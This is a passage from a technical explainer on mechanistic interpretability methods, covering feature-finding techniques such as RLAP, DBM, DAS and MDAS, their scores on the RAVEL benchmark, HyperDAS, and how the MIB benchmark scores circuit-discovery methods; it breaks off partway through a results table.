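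### Directions learned from concept labels

A relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) learns its directions from labels such as "Paris: Europe". The method comes from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, who wanted to remove a concept such as gender from word vectors while changing the vectors as little as possible. Training is a contest. A linear classifier with weights θ tries to predict the concept, and a projection deletes *k* directions from the vector before the classifier receives it:

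min over θ, max over W: sum of CE(θᵀ(I − WᵀW)*h*, concept label)

CE stands for cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Training adjusts the classifier's θ to lower the loss and the projection's W to raise it. If even the best classifier ends up no better than guessing, the deleted directions contained everything a linear classifier could use. Huang and colleagues take these directions as the feature and swap them instead of deleting them.

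INLP, one of the methods in the CEBaB comparison, has a similar aim but deletes one direction at a time. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that for linear regression this can remove more directions than necessary. Deleting the single direction given by the covariance between the vectors and the label is enough to prevent a linear predictor from using the vectors to predict the label, but INLP generally deletes a different direction first.

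An exact projection either deletes a direction or keeps it, and the contest between the classifier and the projection is hard to optimise over such all-or-nothing choices. The method is called "relaxed" because it also allows partial deletions during training. It alternates between updating the classifier and updating the projection, and after each projection update it moves the result back into the allowed range.

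RLAP is still a probe, so it may find directions that the model does not use. Its labels describe the city in the text and contain no information about what the later layers do.

### Features learned from intervention results

Binary masking (DBM) and DAS train on interventions. Each training example consists of an original input, a counterfactual input and the answer the model should give after the swap. For "Paris is in the continent of", with Tokyo as the counterfactual, the desired answer is "Asia".

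DBM keeps a given set of coordinates and learns which of them to swap. With 4,096 neurons there are far too many possible sets to try one by one, so DBM begins with partial swaps. It gives each coordinate a trainable number *m* and mixes the values from the two inputs:

new value = (1 − *s*) × original value + *s* × counterfactual value, where *s* = σ(*m*/T)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. T is a temperature that falls during training, which pushes each coordinate towards a full swap or no swap. For example, when *m* = 0.5, *s* is 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.99 at T = 0.1.

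The loss is the cross-entropy of the desired answer. If the model gives "Asia" a probability of 0.2 after the swap, the loss is 1.61, and at a probability of 0.8 it is 0.22. Huang and colleagues add an L1 penalty on the mask to keep the feature small, but Mueller and colleagues do not. Training changes only the mask.

MIB calls the method desiderata-based masking, a name that goes back to *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023). The desiderata were a list of effects that interventions on the right components should have, and the mask covered whole components. Rounding the trained mask to zeros and ones barely changed the results.

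DAS uses the same kind of training example, but it learns the directions themselves. It starts with *k* random directions at right angles to each other. For each pair of inputs, it swaps the values along the current directions, computes the cross-entropy loss on the desired answer, and turns the directions slightly to lower it. The language model's weights again stay fixed.

In the two-neuron model with *k* = 1, DAS has only an angle to learn. If the single training pair is Paris and Tokyo, two directions give the desired sum of 8. One is the diagonal. The other runs from the Paris vector to the Tokyo vector, so it copies the whole Tokyo vector and changes the language as well. Adding a pair of Paris and Cairo, where Cairo's vector is (7, 3), rules out the second direction. Swapping Cairo into Paris along the Paris–Tokyo line gives a sum of 4.9, while the diagonal gives the desired 10. With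 enough varied pairs, DAS should settle on the diagonal.

The DAS paper tested this on a network trained to take two pairs of objects and output true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. The hypothesis was that the network first computes two variables, one for each pair, that represent whether its objects match. With the directions that DAS learned, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on the training pairs. The best assignment of the two variables to separate groups of neurons reached 73%.

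Researchers must choose *k*, the number of directions, before training. Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the carried 1 in addition, but half the dimensions of the residual stream for the letter that answers a multiple-choice question. In RAVEL, DAS mostly did best with 512 or 2,048 directions. RLAP usually needed only 32 or 128 for concepts that a linear classifier predicts well, so changing a concept may take more directions than reading it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of directions during training by placing a mask over the rotated coordinates.

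DAS can use functions other than a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it with any learnable, invertible function, which would also allow curved features. The function divides the vector into one part for each causal variable and a remainder that does not affect behaviour.

### Leaving the other concepts alone

In RAVEL, the loss for plain DAS includes only cases where the answer should change. In the two-neuron model with *k* = 2, DAS could swap the whole vector, get every continent right and every language wrong, and still have a perfect loss. Huang and colleagues therefore developed multi-task versions of both methods, MDAS and MDBM. These also train on prompts about other attributes, where the desired answer after the swap is the original one:

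total loss = loss on the target attribute + average loss on the other attributes

Suppose we swap the continent feature from Tokyo into Paris, and language and country are the only other attributes. The model then gives "Asia" a probability of 0.8 on the continent prompt, "French" 0.5 on the language prompt and "France" 0.25 on the country prompt. The three losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39. MDAS adds the average of the last two, 1.04, to the first, for a total of 1.26. Plain DAS would count only the 0.22, which leaves little to improve. Most of the MDAS loss comes from damage to the other attributes, so training pushes strongly toward a narrower feature.

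The second term also discourages unnecessary coordinates, and MDBM generally worked better without the L1 penalty.

MIB's causal model gives a desired answer for every pair of inputs, including pairs where the swap should change nothing. For the city attributes, MIB therefore trains DAS and DBM both to change the answer when the swap should change it and to keep the answer when it shouldn't. This makes them closer to RAVEL's multi-task versions, MDAS and MDBM, than to RAVEL's DAS and DBM, although MIB doesn't use the multi-task names.

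### Learning coordinates and selecting them

The methods differ in what information they use and at what stage they use it. In the table, "desired outputs" are the answers the model should give after interventions.

| Method | Learns its coordinates from | Selects the feature in RAVEL using | Selects the feature in MIB using |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | hidden vectors only | concept labels | desired outputs |
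| SAE | hidden vectors only | concept labels | desired outputs |
| RLAP | concept labels | no separate step | not compared |
| DBM | nothing (keeps the neurons) | desired outputs, target attribute | desired outputs |
| MDBM | nothing (keeps the neurons) | desired outputs, all attributes | not compared |
| DAS | desired outputs, target attribute in RAVEL | no separate step | no separate step |
| MDAS | desired outputs, all attributes | no separate step | not compared |

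Both benchmarks also include a baseline that swaps the whole vector and learns nothing.

RAVEL lists PCA and SAEs as unsupervised. Their coordinates are learned without concept labels, but the classifier that picks the features needs them. In MIB, a DBM mask picks the features instead, so SAEs get the same kind of supervision as DAS, though only at the selection stage. This tests the SAE's dictionary more fairly, because a low score is less likely to be the result of poorly chosen features.

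Selecting features still can't create a missing direction. If an SAE's dictionary for the two-neuron model contained only the two neuron axes, a mask over its features would fail in the same way as a mask over neurons. But the dictionary doesn't need a single feature for each concept. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that an SAE could match DAS if some set of its features spanned the directions DAS finds.

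Researchers can train an SAE once and then search its dictionary for any number of concepts, whereas DAS has to learn new directions for each concept. In RAVEL, one SAE training pass over 100,000 stored hidden vectors took about 100 seconds, since it doesn't run the language model again. DAS with 128 directions took about 50 seconds for every 1,000 interventions.

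## What does RAVEL measure, and what did its first comparison find?

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether a method can find a feature that carries one attribute of an entity and leaves its other attributes alone. Huang and colleagues built it from five types of entity, with 23 attributes in total:

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
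|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | continent, country, time zone, language, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, gender, country of birth, year of birth, year of the award |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | past tense, third-person singular, pronunciation, definition |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | size, colour, texture, biological category |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | industry, work location, duty, gender bias |

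Some of these attributes are closely related. A city's country determines its continent, but not the other way round. Its time zone usually indicates its country. Latitude and longitude are largely unrelated, but both are numbers. The attributes also differ in how many values they can take. Texture has two (hard and soft), continent has six, longitude has 317, and each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense.

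### Prompts, filtering and splits

An attribute prompt asks for one attribute of an entity. Some are plain sentences, such as "Paris is in the continent of". Others imitate a data file, with a field for the city and an empty one for its continent, and many give a worked example first. An entity prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", mentions the entity without asking about any attribute; Huang and colleagues took the entity prompts from Wikipedia. In every test the original input is an attribute prompt, while the counterfactual can be either kind.

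A city is of little use for testing a "country" feature if the model can't correctly name the city's country. Huang and colleagues therefore ranked the entities and templates by how often Llama2-7B answered correctly, and kept the best. That left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities, and 30 to 90 templates per type. On this selection, the model's accuracy ranges from 94.3% for laureates and physical objects to 97.1% for cities. For latitude and longitude, any answer within two degrees counts as correct.

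RAVEL splits its data in two ways. The Entity split tests whether a feature works for entities, such as cities, that were not in the training data. The benchmark uses half the entities for training, a quarter for tuning the method's settings and a quarter for testing, all with the same templates. The Context split tests whether a feature works for new wordings, so it divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same.

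The Context split lets a method memorize the facts about each entity. When Huang and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on layer 7, the probes were at least 99% accurate on new templates for every attribute. On new entities, their accuracy was 96% for continent, 18% for latitude, 1% for a laureate's birth year and 0% for a verb's past tense. A probe can't predict a past tense that was missing from its training labels, but an interchange intervention can in principle transfer one because it copies whatever value the counterfactual vector holds.

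### Scoring a feature

One test pair in the code that Huang and colleagues published has the original input "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" and the counterfactual input "in what is now southern Vancouver". If the swapped feature is supposed to hold the country, the model should answer "Canada". If it is supposed to hold something else, such as the language, the answer should stay "Japan". (The listed continuation of the counterfactual text is "Island", so the sentence was presumably about Vancouver Island and not the city. The country is the same either way.)

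RAVEL summarises many such tests in two scores:

Cause = share of swaps that give the counterfactual entity's value, on prompts about the target attribute

Iso = share of swaps that leave the original entity's value in place, on prompts about another attribute, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Suppose we test a proposed "continent" feature with four pairs of cities, and country and language are the only other attributes. These are the model's answers after each swap:

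| Original | Counterfactual | Continent prompt | Country prompt | Language prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Tokyo | Asia ✓ | France ✓ | Japanese ✗ |
| Tokyo | Cairo | Africa ✓ | Japan ✓ | Japanese ✓ |
| Cairo | Lima | South America ✓ | Peru ✗ | Spanish ✗ |
| Lima | Paris | South America ✗ | Peru ✓ | Spanish ✓ |

Three of the four continent answers changed as they should, so Cause is 0.75. The country answer stayed the same in three of the four swaps and the language answer in two, so Iso is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, or about 0.63. The Disentangle score, the average of Cause and Iso, is about 0.69.

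### The results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues reported these Disentangle scores, in percent, for each method at its best layer, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement of the vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP (adversarial probe) | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
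| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods that train on interventions rank highest on the Entity split, and MDAS ranks first on both splits. Huang and colleagues conclude that more supervision gives better results. The SAE is a partial exception, because it nearly ties RLAP on the Entity split even though its dictionary was learned without concept labels. It scores higher than RLAP on cities, verbs and physical objects, and lower on laureates and occupations. On the Context split, RLAP leads the SAE by about four points.

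### Doing nothing scores almost 50

If an intervention changes nothing, the model still gives the original entity's value on prompts about the target attribute. That value is wrong whenever the two entities differ, so Cause should be about 0. On prompts about other attributes, correct answers stay correct, so Iso equals the model's ordinary accuracy. That accuracy averages 95.4% over the five types, which gives a Disentangle score of about 48. The score would be 50 if the model made no mistakes.

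This assumes that the test pairs differ in the target attribute. If they didn't, doing nothing would sometimes count as a successful change. We can check this for size, which has only four values (mm, cm, m and km). If pairs were drawn without regard to size, at least about a quarter would match, and an intervention with no effect would have a Cause score of 25% or more. On the Entity split, DBM's feature for size had a Cause score of 2.0% and an Iso score of 98.0%, so nearly all of the pairs must differ in size. Its feature for birth year scored 0.3% and 98.6%. Both features do almost nothing, and their Disentangle scores are 50.0 and 49.5. For texture, DBM had a Cause score of 30.0% and an Iso score of 97.7%, which could be a real effect or could mean that some pairs share a texture.

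The results of the first comparison look much weaker against this baseline. Full replacement and PCA scored below the 50 that an intervention with no effect would get. The SAE and RLAP scored about 50 on the Entity split, as did DBM on the Context split. Only DAS, MDBM and MDAS scored clearly above 50 on both splits, and MDAS's best result was about 66 out of a possible 100.

However, a score below 50 doesn't mean that a feature has no effect. Full replacement should in theory also score 50, because it changes every answer, including those that should stay the same. In practice it scores about 40, presumably because the model also holds information about the entity at other tokens, so replacing one vector leaves a mixture of information about both entities. PCA worked best with its largest features, which come close to full replacement. On cities, its Cause score was 42% and its Iso score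 was 35%, so roughly a fifth of the answers matched neither city.

Two features with opposite faults can also get similar Disentangle scores. For the past tense of unseen verbs, the DAS feature changed almost everything about the verb (Cause 92.0%, Iso 11.9%) and the MDAS feature changed almost nothing (Cause 1.2%, Iso 88.4%), but their Disentangle scores were 52 and 45. To do better, a method would have to make the model give "walked" as the past tense of "write" while still giving "writes" as its third-person form. Llama2-7B may not represent verbs in a way that allows this.

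### What the SAE's features did

The two component scores are much more informative than their average. The table gives Cause and then Iso, in percent, for the city attributes on the Entity split.

| Attribute | SAE | RLAP | DAS | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 15 / 83 | 21 / 89 | 86 / 67 | 69 / 92 |
| Country | 70 / 40 | 56 / 38 | 84 / 30 | 66 / 83 |
| Language | 5 / 92 | 48 / 45 | 74 / 36 | 52 / 86 |
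| Latitude | 17 / 92 | 48 / 58 | 63 / 53 | 48 / 91 |
| Longitude | 21 / 93 | 54 / 38 | 57 / 50 | 46 / 93 |
| Time zone | 14 / 91 | 50 / 41 | 74 / 71 | 62 / 93 |

The SAE and RLAP reach similar averages in different ways. Swapping most of the SAE's features hardly changes the model's answers, so their Disentangle scores come almost entirely from Iso. The exception is its country feature, which has a higher Cause score than MDAS's, but swapping it also damages most of the other answers. Swapping RLAP's features changes about half of the answers, including many that should stay the same.

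Reconstruction error affects every SAE swap in RAVEL, but it doesn't seem to be the main problem on cities. For four of the six attributes, 91% to 93% of the answers stayed the same, compared with the model's ordinary accuracy of 97%. The SAE may have disrupted more answers on occupations. Its feature for duty changed only 4% of the answers it should have changed and almost a third of those it should have left alone.

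The low Cause scores could mean that the dictionary lacks features that carry the language, or that the selection step missed them. That step used a sparse linear classifier, which favours features that predict the language, whether or not the model uses them to answer. The training set was also small, with about six hidden vectors for every feature in the dictionary. The comparison therefore shows only that this SAE did poorly with this selection rule, not that SAEs fail in general. *SAEBench* (2025), a later set of tests for SAEs, replaces the classifier with a mask trained on interventions.

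RLAP's result also illustrates why reading a concept isn't enough. On the Context split, probes could read every city attribute perfectly from the vectors, but the features RLAP found scored only 48.5 on cities, no better than doing nothing.

### Larger features change more

The size of a feature is the number of coordinates that the swap replaces. Huang and colleagues varied it from about 1% to about 50% of the available coordinates. Larger features generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores. Each added coordinate can bring in more of the target attribute, but also other attributes.

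MDAS got high scores with features that covered only 4% of the vector's dimensions. But a method that can't separate an attribute from the others can still get an average score of about 48 by shrinking the feature until it does nothing. This may explain why some DBM and SAE features have an Iso score above 90% and a Cause score close to zero.

### Attributes that no method separates

Huang and colleagues also counted how often swapping the feature for one city attribute changed the answer about another. With DAS, swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because time zones such as "Europe/Paris" usually begin with the name of a continent. MDAS, which also trains on the other attributes, removed most of these side effects.

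Country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude, but language and continent can be separated. All five supervised methods had trouble with the two hard pairs even though they train on different objectives, which suggests that the difficulty lies in how Llama2-7B stores these facts.

The Iso score averages over all the other attributes, so it can stay high even when a feature fails on a single pair. A country feature that always changed the language but never affected the other four attributes would still have an Iso score of 80%, and MDAS's country feature had 83%. With MDAS, the difficulty can also show up as a low Cause score. On the Context split, MDAS's language feature had an Iso score of 90% but changed the language only 20% of the time, compared with 54% for plain DAS.

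For some pairs of attributes, it isn't obvious that a faithful feature should get a perfect score. To get one, a "country" feature would have to make the model say that Paris is in Japan, but still say that it is in Europe and that people there speak French. If the model works out the continent from the country, changing the country should change the continent too, but RAVEL would count that as an error. Huang and colleagues treat inseparable pairs as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

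### Which layer to use

The country feature found by MDAS was better separated from other attributes in deeper layers, up to layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Features from the earliest layers didn't work on unseen cities. From layer 8 onwards the Cause score was fairly high, and the Iso score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues conclude that Llama2-7B gradually separates the attributes as it processes the city's name. The evidence comes from one method, though, and MDAS may also find the right directions more easily in later layers.

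Two later papers found similar depths in newer models of the same family, which also have 32 layers. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that scores for cities peaked around layer 15 of Llama3-8B. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used MDAS to look for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B and settled on layer 14. However, the best layer depends on the type of entity. Huang and colleagues used layer 7 in their detailed results for every entity type except cities.

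### How much of MDAS's lead comes from its loss?

The paper that introduced RAVEL also introduced MDAS, and the two parts of the MDAS loss match the two scores that Disentangle averages. MDBM is the only other method with such a loss, so we should expect the metric to favor both methods.

The multi-task loss raised DAS's score by 3.6 points on the Entity split and 8.3 on the Context split, and DBM's by 1.5 and 4.1. Even without it, DAS beat the SAE by 8 and 10 points and RLAP by 8 and 6, though plain DAS's loss also matches half of the metric. The match between loss and metric doesn't make the result circular, because the test uses entities or templates that were absent from training. But it does mean that MDAS, unlike the SAE, was built for this particular test.

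MDAS's lead over DAS also varies by entity type. On the Entity split, it beat DAS by 11 points on cities and by 4 to 5 on laureates and occupations, but trailed slightly on physical objects and by 2 points on verbs. All these figures come from a single run on one language model, so small differences may not be reliable.

### HyperDAS chooses the token as well

Huang and colleagues looked only at the last token of an entity's name, and they expected that better methods would use others too. HyperDAS, which Sun and colleagues developed, does this with a second neural network, called a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork receives a description such as "the country of a city", along with the hidden vectors from the language model's runs on the two inputs. It then does two things:

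1. It scores every pairing of a token in the original input with a token in the counterfactual input, and selects the pairs to use for the swap. For "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it might pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris".
2. It computes a vector *v* from the description and the two runs, and uses it to adjust a shared set of directions R′, 128 of them in the main experiments, to suit the concept.

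The adjustment is a reflection:

R = R′(I − 2*vv*ᵀ / *v*ᵀ*v*)

A reflection keeps the directions at length 1 and at right angles to each other. In the two-neuron model, where the continent lies along the diagonal, *v* = (0.29, −0.71) turns the first neuron's axis, (1, 0), into the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). Once the hypernetwork has chosen the tokens and directions, the swap works as in DAS.

Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with MDAS on Llama3-8B. This table shows the average of each method's Cause and Iso scores for each type of entity. In the symmetric version of HyperDAS, training pushes the hypernetwork to choose the same place whether it is taking a value out of a text or putting one in.

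| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupation | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical object | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verb | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

These scores aren't comparable with those from 2024. The model is different, the verb data include only the past tense and the third-person form, and most of the test entities also appear in training. MDAS scored only 46 and 47 on those two verb attributes with Llama2-7B, even on the Context split.

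HyperDAS clearly improves on MDAS for cities in both versions. Its lead on verbs disappears in the symmetric version, which accounts for most of the drop in its average from 84.7 to 76.9. If a feature is where a model holds a concept, one would expect to read and write it at the same place. But in the ordinary version, the hypernetwork usually took the value from the last token of a three-token city name and wrote it to the second-to-last. In late layers, it sometimes wrote to punctuation in prompts that imitate data files. The model may hold information there that nobody had looked for, or the hypernetwork may only have found an effective place to change the output.

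Sun and colleagues report this problem in an early set-up, where the hypernetwork could detect which attribute the prompt was about. It learned to swap only when that was the target attribute, which gives good Cause and Iso scores without separating any attributes. They blocked this shortcut by hiding the part of the prompt that names the attribute. It is harder to block in prompts with worked examples, because text such as "city to country: Rome is in Italy" comes before "Tokyo", so the vector at "Tokyo" may already encode that the prompt is about countries.

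Two of their other results also show the effect of the scoring rule. A single symmetric HyperDAS trained on all five entity types scored 54.8, with Iso scores above 94% and Cause scores between 2% and 22%. When they let the hypernetwork choose tokens for cities but swapped whole vectors, the Disentangle score was 49.1, with Iso at 97.4% and Cause at 0.8%. In both cases, training produced interventions that seldom changed the answer.

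HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS to train on one attribute. But HyperDAS can use less memory when there are many attributes, because one hypernetwork covers them all. For 23 attributes, Sun and colleagues estimate 68 GB for HyperDAS and 110 GB for MDAS.

### Later results on three city attributes

MIB includes a smaller version of RAVEL, which covers only the continent, country and language of cities and reports a single accuracy instead of the Disentangle score. Two newer methods have results on it. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, learn a subspace much as DAS does, but they take the desired answers from the language model's own probabilities, so they don't need a list of correct answers. An entry described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition based on MIB, replaces the rotation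 in DAS with a non-linear featurizer. These are the accuracies on Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, averaged over layers:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 56 |
| Programmable Semantic Interventions | 64 | 54 | 60 |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Non-linear featurizer | 83 | 70 | 72 |

The random subspace that Muratore and Mathis added as a control shows that the baseline score is high here too. Half of the test pairs involve an attribute that the swap should leave unchanged, so a swap with little effect gets most of those right. DAS scores only 7 points above the control for country and language, and Muratore and Mathis's method scores 2 to 4 points above it on all three attributes. They attribute their method's weakness on this task to the model's probabilities, which are often spread over many answers. For continent, the most probable answer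 on their list was correct for only 44% of the prompts, so the method often trained towards a wrong or uncertain target.

The non-linear featurizer scores 8 to 12 points higher than DAS. A linear subspace may therefore miss part of how the model stores these attributes, but a more flexible function can also fit the desired answers in ways that have less to do with the model.

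## How does MIB compare methods for finding circuits?

The three city attributes belong to MIB's causal variable track, which tests features much as RAVEL does. MIB's other track compares methods for finding a circuit, the whole pathway that a model uses to get from a text to its answer. This track only tests whether a method finds the right parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a separate benchmark for explaining what each part does.

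### Tasks, models and the leaderboard

The two tracks share four tasks, and the causal variable track adds the RAVEL data on cities. Mueller and colleagues chose two well-studied tasks, indirect object identification (IOI) and arithmetic, and two less-studied ones.

| Task | Example | Texts for training / validation / each test set | Models in the circuit track |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 10,000 / 10,000 / 1,000 | all four |
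| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | addition 34,400 / 4,920 / 1,000; subtraction 17,400 / 2,484 / 1,000 | Llama-3.1 |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | 110 / 50 / 50 | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| ARC, school science questions | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four options | Easy 2,251 / 570 / 1,188; Challenge 1,119 / 299 / 586 | Easy: Gemma-2, Llama-3.1; Challenge: Llama-3.1 |

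The models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB only pairs a model with a task if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, because it makes little sense to look for the circuit behind a skill the model lacks. GPT-2, for example, gets 6% on MCQA, so that pair is excluded. MIB also leaves Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 out of arithmetic because they write numbers one digit at a time. This leaves twelve pairs, with addition and subtraction counted as separate tasks.

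Every text comes with fixed counterfactuals. For IOI, the circuit track replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as Bob, leaving the sentence with no right answer. The arithmetic counterfactuals change the numbers, and those for MCQA and ARC reorder or relabel the options.

MIB has a public test set that anyone can download and a private one kept only on the benchmark's server. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data. To enter the circuit track, a team uploads either an importance score for every component or nine circuits of increasing size. The leaderboard is still open. In September 2026 the top entry was Matryoshka Attribution, according to its developers in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026).

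### Scoring one circuit

A circuit consists of nodes, which are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges between them. Each node reads the sum of what earlier components have added to the residual stream, and an edge is one earlier component's contribution to that sum. To leave an edge out of the circuit, MIB replaces that contribution with the one from the counterfactual run, but only in the receiving node's input.

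Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. MIB measures performance, *m*, as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, usually the correct answer to the counterfactual. Then:

faithfulness = (*m* of the circuit − *m* of the empty circuit) / (*m* of the full model − *m* of the empty circuit)

The empty circuit is a run in which counterfactual values replace everything. If "Mary" leads "John" by 4 in the full model and trails by 1 in the empty circuit, a circuit with a tenth of the edges and a lead of 3 has a faithfulness of (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A circuit with half the edges and a lead of 5 has a faithfulness of 1.2. Its lead can exceed the full model's because it leaves out edges that reduce the right answer's lead.

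Some methods select edges, some select whole nodes and some select single neurons in a node's output. To compare them, Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and a share of its neurons as the same share of those edges:

weighted edge count = sum, over the circuit's edges, of (the sender's neurons in the circuit / all the sender's neurons)

If a head has 100 outgoing edges, including the whole head adds 100 to the count, and including a quarter of its neurons adds 25. The circuit's size is this count divided by the number of edges in the model.

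### CPR and CMD

A method can produce circuits of any size, so MIB plots faithfulness against size and computes two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and 0 is best.

CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*,  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

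Here *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share *k* of the edges. Since nobody can test every size, the benchmark applies the trapezoidal rule to a few of them, which means that it multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends. Take a method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1:

| Sizes | Width | Average *f* | Adds to CPR | Average distance from 1 | Adds to CMD |
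|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.99 | | 0.19 |

(The rule overstates CMD a little where the curve crosses 1. Straight lines between the four points would enclose an area of 0.15.)

A second method, with a faithfulness of 0, 1, 1 and 1, finds circuits that match the full model exactly from size 0.1 onwards. Its CPR is 0.95 and its CMD is 0.05, so it does better than the first method on CMD but worse on CPR. Mueller and colleagues think CPR suits a search for the components that help the model answer correctly, while CMD suits an explanation of everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance. They build circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest scores, and circuits for CMD from the edges with the largest absolute scores,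 so that harmful edges are included too.

MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. The interval from 50% to 100% therefore takes up half of the range. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ordering of the edges gets a CPR of about 0.25 from this interval alone, because faithfulness has to rise from about 0 to 1 within it. The corresponding CMD is 0.75. Small circuits have little effect on the scores. If faithfulness jumps from 0 to 1 when a method's circuits reach 10% of the edges, the method's CMD is 0.07, compared with 0.01 if the jump happens at 1%.

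Both metrics also average over the test texts, so a circuit can reach a faithfulness of 1 by exceeding the model's logit difference on some texts and falling short on others. This matters most where the model makes many mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1 gets 122 of the 586 public test questions in ARC Challenge wrong. A circuit that copies the model well should get the same ones wrong.

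### How the methods score edges

Exact activation patching tests one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the counterfactual one, runs the rest of the model and records how much *m* falls. This takes one run of the model for every edge on every pair of texts. Mueller and colleagues excluded methods that ran for more than a week, so exact patching has scores for only the two smallest of the four models. ACDC, an older search method that they did not include, permanently removes an edge if performance stays within a set tolerance. It also needs one run per candidate edge, as *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes.

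Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once from slopes:

estimated effect = (original value − counterfactual value) × slope of *m*

The slope is how fast *m* changes as the receiving component's input changes, and a single backward pass gives the slopes for all the edges. But the slope at the original value can be misleading. Suppose *m* rises one for one with an edge's value until the value reaches 1, and then stays flat. Replacing an original value of 2 with a counterfactual value of 0 lowers *m* by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

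EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two values. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.4, so the estimated effect is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the two texts only at the model's input, and the model computes everything after that as usual. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, blends the values inside the model, one layer at a time. With five steps on Llama-3.1, EAP-IG-inputs needs about 5 runs, while EAP-IG-activations needs about 160, five for each of the model's 32 layers.

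The information flow routes (IFR) method uses neither counterfactuals nor interventions. It gives an edge a high score if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input. An output can make up much of that input without affecting the answer, so IFR has a weakness similar to a probe's.

Some methods learn a mask like DBM's, but over edges instead of coordinates. Training keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, while a penalty on the mask keeps the circuit small. MIB's example is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which tests many edges together but needs too much memory for the larger models.

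### The first scores

The table gives CMD and then CPR on the public test set for selected pairs. The last column is for InterpBench, the small model with a designed circuit. NAP-IG is EAP-IG applied to nodes instead of edges. All methods except the random scores and IFR use counterfactual values to find circuits.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | InterpBench |
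|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | – | 0.36 / 0.85 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.11 / 1.04 | 0.71 |
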